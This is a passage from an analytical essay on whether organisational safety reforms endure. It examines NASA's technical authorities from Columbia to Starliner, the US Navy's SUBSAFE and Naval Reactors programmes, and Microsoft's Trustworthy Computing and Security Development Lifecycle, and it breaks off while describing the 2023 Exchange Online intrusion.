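Critics could reply that the field centres depended on the large programmes for work and money. A centre director who wants to keep a programme has a reason not to obstruct it, which is close to the conflict the auditors described in 1990. NASA's later rules partly addressed this by requiring that the technical authorities' funding come from outside the programmes they judged. But the authorities still worked in centres whose futures depended on those programmes.

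The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel that assessed NASA's response to the Columbia accident, concluded in 2005 that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations that the accident investigation board wanted completed before another launch. Seven of the group's 26 members added a much harsher statement. They argued that NASA's leaders had let unrealistic launch dates shape the work, had not demanded consistent engineering rigour and had missed an opportunity to change the habits behind the accident. Moving technical authority between warrant holders and engineering departments, in either direction, would not have answered this criticism.

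In July 2005, the first shuttle to fly after the Columbia accident also lost a large piece of foam. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA waited almost a year before launching another.

The next launch publicly tested the new arrangement. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying until NASA had redesigned part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them, and the flight ended safely. Neither man had appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

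Before Columbia was lost in 2003, worries about foam had never reached NASA's administrator in a form that required a decision. In 2006, two senior officials recorded their objections to a shuttle launch, and the administrator had to take responsibility for rejecting them. This was an improvement, but it also confirmed that neither official had the power to stop a launch.

NASA eventually settled on three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. Before a manager accepts a significant remaining safety risk, NASA's rules require the relevant authority to agree and the people exposed to the risk, or their representative, to consent. If the manager and the authority disagree, either can take the matter to the next level of management.

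Another reform that has lasted is the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA set up in 2003, shortly before the Board published its report. Through the Center, specialists from across the agency run tests and analyses independently of the programmes. It can give a worried engineer better evidence but has no power to halt a mission.

After Columbia's loss, the shuttle flew 22 times without another fatal accident before it was retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the reforms made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

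### The Starliner flight

After the shuttle retired, NASA began paying companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies would own the spacecraft, and NASA's Commercial Crew Program would certify the vehicles and buy flights on them. The technical authorities now had to judge vehicles that NASA had not designed.

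Boeing's spacecraft, Starliner, carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days but kept the spacecraft at the station while engineers studied the problem (NASA, 2026). Starliner returned without its crew in September. The two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, came home on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March.

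NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and released the report a year later. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had worked, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), and identified three root causes:

- NASA had taken a "hands-off" approach early in the programme, so it did not have enough data or knowledge about the spacecraft.
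- Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, and its thrusters operated in conditions beyond those in which they had been qualified.
- The Commercial Crew Program was so keen to have two successful providers that it accepted more risk.

The first cause resembles what happened to the shuttle in 1996. NASA again relied on a contractor for detailed checks and monitored the work less closely. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, used the same two terms when he said the agency had not applied "insight versus oversight" consistently, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Unlike the shuttle, Starliner did not belong to NASA, so the agency also needed contractual rights to see some of the evidence.

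*NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, from the agency's inspector general, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had the right to obtain some data from Boeing's flight simulators but did not, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred in them.

Starliner's thrusters had also failed on both of its earlier uncrewed flights. Aerospace America reported Isaacman as saying that the investigations into those flights often stopped before finding the direct cause, and in some cases identified the wrong one. NASA then accepted the risk of further thruster problems on the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat, an example of the normalisation of deviance.

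Schedule pressure had also returned. Over about five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Investigators linked this to stress, fatigue and loss of trust, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). Staff who always expect to launch within a few months have little chance to start a year-long test.

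NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Isaacman cautioned that this did not mean the events were comparable. A mishap can qualify if it costs at least $2 million or if a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman said Starliner had cost the government about 100 times the $2 million threshold. The Space Review noted that NASA had recently put a research aircraft's wheels-up landing in the same category, although nobody on board was hurt. According to Michigan Public (2026), the Starliner report described the mission as ultimately successful in preserving crew safety.

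### What the technical authorities achieved

While Starliner was at the station, leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing signalled that they were ready to accept the risk of bringing the crew home in it, according to a passage from the Starliner report reproduced in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*. The technical authorities, the space station programme and NASA's flight operations staff felt that those leaders undervalued or ignored their input. It took "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers analysed more data before NASA made its final decision.

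The technical authorities felt they were ignored at first, but nobody overruled them on the crew's return. NASA did the extra analysis and chose the cautious option. The post-Columbia arrangement partly worked, because people outside the programme had enough standing to get help from senior officials, but programme leaders still did not take their objections seriously from the beginning.

The passage reports how people felt, and those who disagreed with them also had complaints. Commercial Crew Program staff felt overwhelmed by outside input, according to SpaceQ. Technical teams also told investigators that they had too little time to evaluate data between meetings. Some of the apparent indifference to dissent may have come from a badly organised debate that left people too little time to prepare.

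Apart from the poor organisation, some participants thought that NASA had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had faced the same reversed burden of proof 21 years earlier. One interviewee compared opposing the programme's leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident, saw a familiar pattern of silence and discouraged dissent.

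In 2024, NASA could also use SpaceX to bring the astronauts home. Rejecting Starliner therefore meant embarrassment and a long delay, but it did not leave them stranded for good. Some interviewees wondered whether programme leaders with shuttle experience were too ready to accept risk because shuttle crews had often had no other way home. It is hard to know whether the technical authorities would have prevailed if Starliner had been the only way home.

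The return flight gave some support to their caution. Another thruster failed, in the capsule that would have carried the crew, leaving only one to control movement in the same direction. The investigators said that losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. Starliner landed safely, so the crew would probably have survived the trip, but NASA could not have known that beforehand.

The decision to launch Starliner is a more serious problem for the technical authorities than the decision about its return. NASA's rules require their agreement before a programme accepts a major safety risk. If NASA followed those rules, the authorities either agreed to fly with the unresolved thruster problem or lost an appeal. Starliner's design also lacked the required protection against two failures during the engine burns that bring it back from orbit. The flaw dated from early development, but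 nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

A technical authority responsible for a requirement cannot enforce it if nobody notices that the design violates it. The Columbia board had concentrated on giving engineers independence and the power to refuse waivers. On Starliner, independent engineers could still know too little about the vehicle, a problem that the board's recommendation did not fully address. These findings cover the technical authorities but include no separate assessment of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center.

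### The safety panel's criticism

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission in its report on 2024, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. But by December 2025 the panel was arguing that NASA had confused its own decision-making by not declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was still in orbit.

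The two assessments are compatible if the first is about the outcome and the second is about the process. But the panel had also approved the 1996 shuttle contract before its effects became clear. In both cases, an outside body with access to NASA's staff and managers initially approved of something that later investigators criticised. Regular outside review helps, but an early review can easily miss a problem that is still developing.

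NASA managers did not use the formal procedure for declaring a mishap, which could have helped clarify who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. Investigators found that overlapping roles between the Commercial Crew Program, the space station programme and Boeing had left this unclear. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that a prompt declaration would have greatly improved communication about it.

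NASA took 21 months to classify the event. Its Office of Inspector General blamed ambiguous reporting requirements and said they were still causing delays. This makes the lapse look less like a deliberate attempt to avoid scrutiny, though ambiguous rules also make it easier for managers to choose the less embarrassing interpretation.

According to NASA's summary, the panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the connected problems behind the agency's biggest challenges, along with staffing, budgets and the way it buys spacecraft. The panel recommended that NASA change how it governs the purchase of human spaceflight systems, reconsider the goals and design of its Artemis III Moon mission, and require mishaps and close calls to be declared promptly. It also praised the agency's efforts to manage risk during a turbulent year.

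The staffing problem could weaken all three technical authorities without changing their formal powers. A reviewer with too many designs to examine may miss the reasons to refuse a waiver, even while keeping the right to refuse it. Budget cuts were set to reduce NASA's workforce to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel warned that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needed to manage its Moon missions safely.

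Isaacman has promised to rebuild NASA's engineering skills, partly by converting contractor jobs into government ones. This would reverse some of the outsourcing that weakened safety oversight in the 1990s. New employees would still need time to learn what departing engineers knew.

### Changes since the report

A week after the report came out, Isaacman replaced the heads of the Commercial Crew Program and of the directorate that contained it. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* noted that his announcement did not mention Starliner, though he had promised leadership changes because of it. Ken Bowersox, who led the directorate, retired. Steve Stich, who led Commercial Crew, moved to the programme developing spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon.

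The two men ran operations and did not hold safety roles, so this was not a purge. Their deputies replaced them on an acting basis, which kept experienced people in charge but also tested the Columbia board's warning that habits can outlast the managers who seemed responsible for them.

NASA made a larger change on 22 May 2026. It merged its two human spaceflight directorates and put the Commercial Crew Program into a division led by Dana Weigel, previously the manager of the space station programme, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). If another spacecraft gets into trouble at the station, it should be clearer who is in charge. But the station programme's managers may find it harder to challenge the crew programme now that both programmes answer to the same person. The station programme was one of the groups that pressed for more analysis in 2024.

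The reorganisation also gave Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, the additional role of chief engineer. NASA (2026) said that this would strengthen its technical backbone and ensure autonomy in critical engineering decisions. Field centre directors still report to him, while the mission directorates report directly to the administrator.

A good argument for this arrangement is that the centres' engineering departments now have a single reporting line to Kshatriya, a very senior official who does not directly manage the missions. This is close to Griffin's idea of two separate lines, and a programme manager should find it hard to ignore an objection from someone so senior.

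The argument against having an associate administrator serve as chief engineer is that someone who helps run the whole agency cannot easily ignore whether its missions fly on time. The Columbia board wanted technical authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Kshatriya also has less time for engineering disputes than a full-time chief engineer would, so his deputy is likely to matter more than before. NASA (2026) announced on 13 October that the astronaut Christina Koch would become acting deputy chief engineer on 1 November, after a retirement.

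The clearest sign of caution so far is the delay to Starliner. In February 2026 NASA was planning a cargo flight as early as April and possibly a crewed flight by the end of the year. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reported that by late June the cargo flight had no firm date and could be as much as a year away. In September the crewed flight was delayed until 2028 because Starliner needed further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

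NASA has waited even though it plans to retire the space station in 2030 and does not have enough flights under contract to keep it fully crewed until then. It can buy more flights from SpaceX, which makes waiting easier. NASA has also kept the aim that investigators blamed for some of its excessive risk-taking. In the same September update, NASA (2026) and Boeing added more crewed Starliner missions to their plans.

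## Submarine safety in the US Navy since 1963

The Columbia board took its idea of an independent technical authority partly from two US Navy programmes, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's ships. SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is meant to keep submarines from flooding and to get them back to the surface if they do. It began after a submarine sank in 1963, and its basic structure was still in place 40 years later, when NASA was trying to learn from it. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) dates that effort from August 2002, six months before Columbia broke apart.

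### The loss of Thresher

USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died, 17 of them civilians. The submarine was nuclear-powered, less than three years old and the first of a new class.

Nobody knows exactly why the USS Thresher sank in 1963. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the crew couldn't reach the equipment to stop it. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice formed in the air pipes and blocked the flow.

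The Navy had some warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 of the same silver-brazed type. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy knew little about the ballast system because it had hardly tested it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, crews had run such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth. After Thresher sank, the court of inquiry ordered a longer test on its sister ship, and ice blocked the air there too.

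The inquiry also found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures at the Navy and its shipyards, and missing or incomplete records of work done on the submarine, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on system safety. The Navy created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, 54 days after the accident, and issued its requirements that December.

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

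SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactor safety. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that this narrow scope made SUBSAFE's extra strictness more practical and easier to accept.

Within that boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction work and testing. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", which includes weld forms, test results and signed records of who did what. If a welder repairs a pipe perfectly but nobody completes the record, the Navy cannot certify the repair. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine.

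In 2003, three independent parts of the Navy's headquarters for building and maintaining ships shared the work:

- The technical authority set the standards and decided on waivers. Its engineers held written authority over particular subjects and answered for their decisions.
- The programme manager ran construction or maintenance, including its cost and schedule, and collected the evidence.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office managed SUBSAFE and audited the organisations doing the work.

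The programme manager presented the evidence to a senior official for certification, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three offices could stop the process until they had resolved a problem. The official also had to discuss any dissenting opinions before approving sea trials. After the trials, there was another review before the submarine could operate without restrictions.

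This arrangement gave safety staff the stop authority that NASA's 1986 office lacked. Waivers were also harder to get. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few, and that programme managers could not adjust a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the office that checked compliance.

The Navy used two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, auditors checked a sample of one submarine's records and equipment. In a functional audit, they examined an organisation's procedures and watched its staff at work. Functional auditors visited private contractors, naval shipyards and the fleet, as well as the headquarters that ran the programme.

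Certification could lapse after a submarine entered service. Anyone working inside the SUBSAFE boundary had to follow a "re-entry" procedure, which identified the work in advance and required signatures from the people who authorised, performed and checked it. The Navy also inspected critical parts at fixed intervals to see whether use or age had weakened them.

### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and led it for almost 34 years. The organisation was so closely tied to him that his retirement in 1982 could easily have weakened it. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the then director's 2003 testimony to Congress, describes how the government tried to prevent this. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the director's authority, and Congress later put the order's provisions into Public Laws 98-525 (1984) and 106-65 (1999).

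Under these rules the director is a four-star admiral, holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and serves for eight years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called eight years the minimum. A director who stays that long is more likely than the managers in the capability trap to still be in the job when the effects of cutting maintenance appear.

Admiral W. J. Houston signed as director in both the 2024 edition (Mueller, Norman and Hughes, 2024) and the May 2026 edition (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) of *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*. His signatures do not show whether the programme's staffing or outside oversight changed between the two editions.

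Naval Reactors owns the technical requirements for a reactor from its design to its disposal. It records the reason for each requirement, so an engineer who thinks one is pointless can find out why it exists. Long careers also help preserve this knowledge. In 2003 the senior managers who reported to Bowman had been in the programme for more than 25 years on average.

He described safety as everyone's responsibility, a phrase a company might also use when it closes a safety team. But he kept a small central section of full-time reactor safety specialists at Naval Reactors. They maintained the safety models, remembered past problems and checked independently that the organisation was not "normalizing" threats.

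Staff at Naval Reactors had several ways to object. Every part of headquarters with a stake in a decision had to record its agreement, and formal systems tracked dissent. If people still disagreed, they presented both sides to the director in person. Bowman said that nobody feared reprisals, although as director he was not in the best position to judge. The Columbia board, which had interviewed NASA staff about the same subject, thought Naval Reactors handled minority opinions much better than NASA did. Naval Reactors' leaders taught that when nobody disagreed, managers had to examine the proposal critically themselves.

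The main weakness of this system is its dependence on the director, who is responsible for buying equipment and managing money as well as for safety. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have no such conflict. Bowman said his staff identified the technically acceptable options before considering cost and schedule, and asked for more time or money if they needed it. That works if the director insists on it, but a less careful director would face few internal checks.

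Outside bodies have mostly praised the programme. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, called it a model for designing and operating nuclear-powered ships. However, in *Naval Reactors* (2024), GAO called for independent analyses of the cost, schedule and quality of work on a new facility for the programme's spent fuel. This concerned a construction project rather than a ship's reactor, but the programme still needed an outside check despite its reputation.

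### Teaching old accidents

The Navy has used SUBSAFE's compulsory annual training to remind staff why the rules exist. Staff watched a video about Thresher and listened to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors reminded them that people were dying as it collapsed.

Naval Reactors also used accidents from outside the Navy in its training, and from 1996 to 2003 it taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of the Challenger accident. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

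The effect of this teaching is hard to separate from that of the audits and signatures. But the teaching does address one reason reforms decay, which is that new staff arrive every year with no memory of the accident.

### The safety record and USS Scorpion

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. *Engineering a Safer World* counts 15. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost one, USS Scorpion, which it had not certified under the programme.

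Counting the early losses exaggerates the improvement, since they include those of primitive submarines from before the Second World War. A fairer comparison starts in 1946. The book lists three losses from then until the end of 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected six or seven losses over the next 40 years, and the chance of no more than one would have been about 1 per cent.

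This is good evidence that submarines became safer, but SUBSAFE may not have been the only reason, because the Navy was also replacing its diesel submarines with nuclear ones. A rate based on three losses is also uncertain. Most descriptions of the programme come from the Navy. Sullivan and Bowman were defending organisations they helped to run, and much of the information in the book's chapter on SUBSAFE came from a rear admiral and a Navy commander.

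Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. In *Submiss*, an essay reprinted in the Senate's record, Bradley (1999) used Navy documents to trace the submarine's lack of certification to pressure on the Navy's schedule. Overhauls were keeping too many submarines out of service during the Cold War, so in 1966 the Navy chose Scorpion to test a shorter and cheaper overhaul. It deferred some of the SUBSAFE work and did not expect to certify the submarine fully until 1974.

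| | Scorpion's overhaul in 1967 | A standard overhaul at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 8 months | Almost 2 years |
| Cost | $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for the reactor | More than $20 million |

Scorpion left the yard without a working emergency system for blowing its ballast tanks, so the Navy limited how deep the submarine could dive. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* describes the same yard period as an "extended overhaul", which is hard to reconcile with Bradley's figures.

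The missing safety work may not have caused the loss. The court of inquiry ruled it out as a cause, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the accident. *Engineering a Safer World* considers a torpedo explosion most likely. Bradley thought the wreckage did not support that theory, and suspected flooding in a poorly maintained submarine. He also noted a 1970 Navy study that pointed to the battery. By his account, the cause is still officially unknown, and much of the evidence was secret when he wrote.

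The claim that no certified submarine has ever been lost is accurate, but it omits that within four years of losing Thresher, the Navy had decided to postpone the reform on Scorpion. It did so openly and with a safeguard, so this was not decay, but it was a partial reversion for the crew, who had to sail without the new equipment. After Scorpion sank, the Navy quietly abandoned the shorter overhauls.

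### Decay in the 1980s

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme later declined, as safety programmes often do. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme to check that staff were still disciplined and careful. In September 1985 it set up an independent Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or were involved in incidents.

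The Navy's chief engineer then asked a group of senior experts to inspect the submarine facilities. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 made this work more urgent. According to Sullivan, the reviews found that past success had caused an unacceptable level of complacency. Staff were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements, and were generally lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration.

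The problem resembled the one outside reviewers described to NASA between 1990 and 2002. But the Navy found it before it lost a certified submarine, and gave the new office real power over certification. The reorganisation strengthened SUBSAFE, so part of what the Columbia board admired in 2003 dated from a repair in 1985 rather than from the original reform in 1963.

Sullivan still named complacency as one of his biggest challenges at the 2003 hearing, SpaceNews reported. He also told Congress he was concerned about staffing and whether his command could keep overseeing submarine work properly. Facing cuts and an ageing workforce, the command had started hiring in 1998 and recruited more than 1,000 engineers, but so many others left that it gained only 300.

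### False test results at Bradken

A system based on written evidence is vulnerable to people who falsify it. Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, and its foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made castings for their hulls. From 1985 to 2017, its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests, according to her plea agreement, as reported in Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*.

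Thomas falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). A judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, and it still had to monitor some of the parts.

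A laboratory employee, not a Navy auditor, discovered the fraud in May 2017 after noticing that somebody had altered the test cards. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers had known before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then misleadingly suggested that they did not result from fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

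Bradken bought the foundry in 2008, so the fraud continued for nine years under a new owner. As part of its agreement with prosecutors, the company created new jobs to oversee the laboratory and installed a records system with controls against fraud. It also agreed to publish an account of its mistakes in a trade journal.

Hull steel helps to keep water out, so SUBSAFE certification presumably depends on records like these. An auditor who checked whether the foundry had a passing test result for each casting would have found one. Having another laboratory retest a sample of the castings would have been a better check. The fraud is also a reason for caution about the safety record, because submarines went to sea with substandard steel for decades and no certified submarine was lost in that time.

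### Whether the Navy's methods would work elsewhere

Sceptics can argue that the Navy's success depends on unusual advantages: it is the only customer for its submarines, its technology changes slowly, and its budget is protected. The first argument is the most convincing. The Navy writes SUBSAFE into its contracts and can refuse to send a submarine to sea until the shipyard complies. A company that sells to the public has many customers, few of whom could inspect its records or would wait for a safer version.

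*Engineering a Safer World* argues that businesses could still adopt most of the SUBSAFE programme. It points out that about 40,000 people were involved in SUBSAFE, many of them employees of private contractors. This shows that private companies can do the work, but these companies did it for a customer, the Navy, that insisted on it.

The argument about technology is weaker, though it has some merit. The Navy changed the SUBSAFE requirements 37 times in the first 11 years, and later adapted them to submarines steered by computer. But the danger of flooding has stayed the same. Engineers know what flooding does to a submarine and can list the parts that must keep water out. It is harder to define what a safety programme should cover when nobody has identified the dangers yet.

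*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) raised a similar objection to research on organisations with very good safety records. Those studies had looked at settings such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where the technology was stable and well understood. The paper argued that the lessons of that research were of limited use for systems like the space shuttle, whose engineers had to make decisions before they fully understood the risks. It did not discuss submarines, which probably fall somewhere between the two.

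The Navy's funding was less secure than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested when it called SUBSAFE "relatively immune" to budget pressure. Two months later, Sullivan told Congress about staff cuts. Scorpion had missed its safety work because the Navy was short of submarines and shipyard capacity, so SUBSAFE has had to withstand pressure on its schedule as well as its staff.

The Navy also benefits because many of the designers and senior managers who work on a submarine go to sea on its first trials, so they share the danger if they have approved bad work. An aircraft manufacturer could copy this practice, but it would matter much less for a product that mainly endangers people outside the company.

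Some of the Navy's methods do not depend on any of these advantages. Almost any organisation could require written evidence before approving something, audit its own headquarters and let its safety office stop the process. It would be harder to bind its future leaders to those rules. Congress put the powers of the Naval Reactors director into law, but the SUBSAFE requirements are in a Navy manual, and the Navy's own leadership decided to defer work on Scorpion.

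## Microsoft's security reforms from 2002 to 2026

Microsoft began a security reform in 2002 to protect customers from attackers rather than accidents. Like other safety reforms, it included a central team and a compulsory review before release. In 2014 Microsoft broke up the central team in charge of the reform and moved its staff to a product division and the legal department. The US Navy had done the opposite in 1985, when it strengthened its submarine safety programme by giving a separate office power over certification.

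### The Gates memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees by email that security was now their top priority. Customers, analysts and politicians had increasingly criticised Microsoft's security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Urges Top Priority for Product Security* (2002). In the memo, which Microsoft has published in full, Gates told staff to choose security whenever it competed with new features. He called the goal Trustworthy Computing, meaning computing as dependable as electricity or the telephone.

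Gates's argument was largely commercial. Microsoft was promoting .NET, a platform for software that works over the internet, and he thought customers would not use it unless they trusted it. He also warned that a flaw in one product changed how customers saw the whole company.

Some of the work had begun by December 2001. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalled a two-hour meeting that month at which he explained software vulnerabilities to Gates and gave him *Writing Secure Code*, a book Howard had co-written. Gates read it within days. One product team spent part of the month searching its software for security problems, and Gates promised similar reviews in the Windows division.

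Microsoft later told SecurityWeek that the entire Windows division stopped development in early February 2002 and put all its developers to work on security. The New York Times had reported a plan to stop development by 7,000 programmers for the month, according to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. The biographical note in *Practical Assurance* on Steve Lipner, one of the leaders of the effort, gives a figure of more than 8,000, including testers and program managers.

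Microsoft's decision to stop work on its main product, despite the delay to its schedule, is good evidence that the reform was real at the start. A former member of Microsoft's security response team wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the memo strengthened security staff in arguments with colleagues who were focused on revenue.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

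Pausing development could improve the code that Microsoft had already written, but programmers would keep writing more. Microsoft therefore turned the work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, described it as a series of steps:

1. Requirements: the product team asks the central security team for an adviser, who stays with the project until release.
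2. Design: the team lists the parts of the software that attackers could reach. It then does "threat modelling", which means working out what attackers might want from each component, how they could get it and what would stop them.
3. Implementation: programmers follow secure coding standards and review the code. They also use tools that scan for common errors or feed the program malformed data to see how it responds.
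4. Verification: while customers test an early version, the team does another round of security reviews and testing, which includes old code carried over from previous versions.
5. Release: the central security team carries out a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is finished.
6. Response: after release, the company fixes newly discovered flaws and looks for the mistakes that caused them.

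Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for any software that handled sensitive information, connected to the internet or was likely to be used in an organisation. Games for very young children were exempt. Engineers working on covered software had to take security training every year.

The Final Security Review was the main release gate. Reviewers re-examined bugs that the product team had decided were irrelevant to security, and checked whether the software could resist attacks recently reported against similar products. A product could not ship without this review, but Lipner and Howard said it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It gave the product team and top management a picture of how secure the software was. The central team could therefore insist on a review, but it is less clear that it could stop a release if management disagreed.

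Under the SDL, Microsoft deliberately kept the central security team small and left product teams responsible for the security of their own software. Lipner and Howard still called a central group "critical" to the process, partly because it ensured that someone outside the product team did the final review.

The early results were encouraging. Lipner and Howard counted 62 security bulletins from Microsoft in the year after the release of the server system Windows 2000, which predated the SDL, and 24 in the year after its successor's release, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Both men helped to run the process they were assessing, and they said it was too early for conclusive claims. Bulletins also record only the flaws that somebody has found. But the comparison measured what happened to the software after customers started using it, rather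 than how much effort Microsoft had put in.

### The break-up in 2014

In July 2014 Microsoft announced it would cut about 18,000 jobs. The second round, on 18 September, cut about 2,100 jobs, including an undisclosed number in the Trustworthy Computing group, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). Engineers who stayed moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division, and policy staff moved to Legal and Corporate Affairs, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*.

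Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the decision in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) and said he had designed the changes himself. He argued that Microsoft had built its security processes for boxed products with a new version every three years. Cloud services changed much faster, and engineers sometimes tested new features on live systems. He thought central tools and oversight were still necessary but no longer enough. He expected the new structure to speed up decisions and place security staff closer to the engineers building the cloud.

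Charney reasonably argued that a review several months before release makes little sense for a service that engineers update continually. He also said that his team would keep company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for Operational Security Assurance, a similar programme for running online services.

The trade press was less positive. Redmond Channel Partner wrote that Microsoft had "effectively shut down" the group, and Infosecurity Magazine titled its article *End of an Icon*. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) pointed out that the security and privacy teams were now in separate business groups.

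Lipner and Howard's paper, written nine years earlier, contains arguments for both sides. They thought the central team was essential, which is a reason to worry about breaking it up. But they also recommended building such a team inside the organisation that develops the software, and they worked in Microsoft's Security Business and Technology Unit. Putting security reviewers in a business division was therefore not completely new in 2014.

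If Charney's description is accurate, Microsoft transferred responsibility for the SDL, but it is less clear whether the team kept its influence. Its members now worked for the division that sold cloud services, so they might have found it harder to challenge that division's managers. They also had to persuade the Windows and Office teams from another part of the company. The job cuts were probably a purge in the sense used here, since several people seem to have lost security roles at once, but there is no sign that Microsoft chose them for defending the reform.

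The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) has survived, at least formally. In early 2026 Microsoft still described it as a set of mandatory processes for developing and operating all its software products, a broader scope than the 2005 version, which had exemptions. This is the company's own description, so it is weak evidence of how strictly product teams follow the processes.

### The 2023 intrusion

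In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in accounts at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud service and got into the accounts of more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the State Department, from which the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private-sector experts that the US government set up to investigate major cyberattacks.

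When someone logs in to cloud email, the provider issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and lets the user in. Anyone who steals the key can forge passes. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and it worked because of several separate failures:

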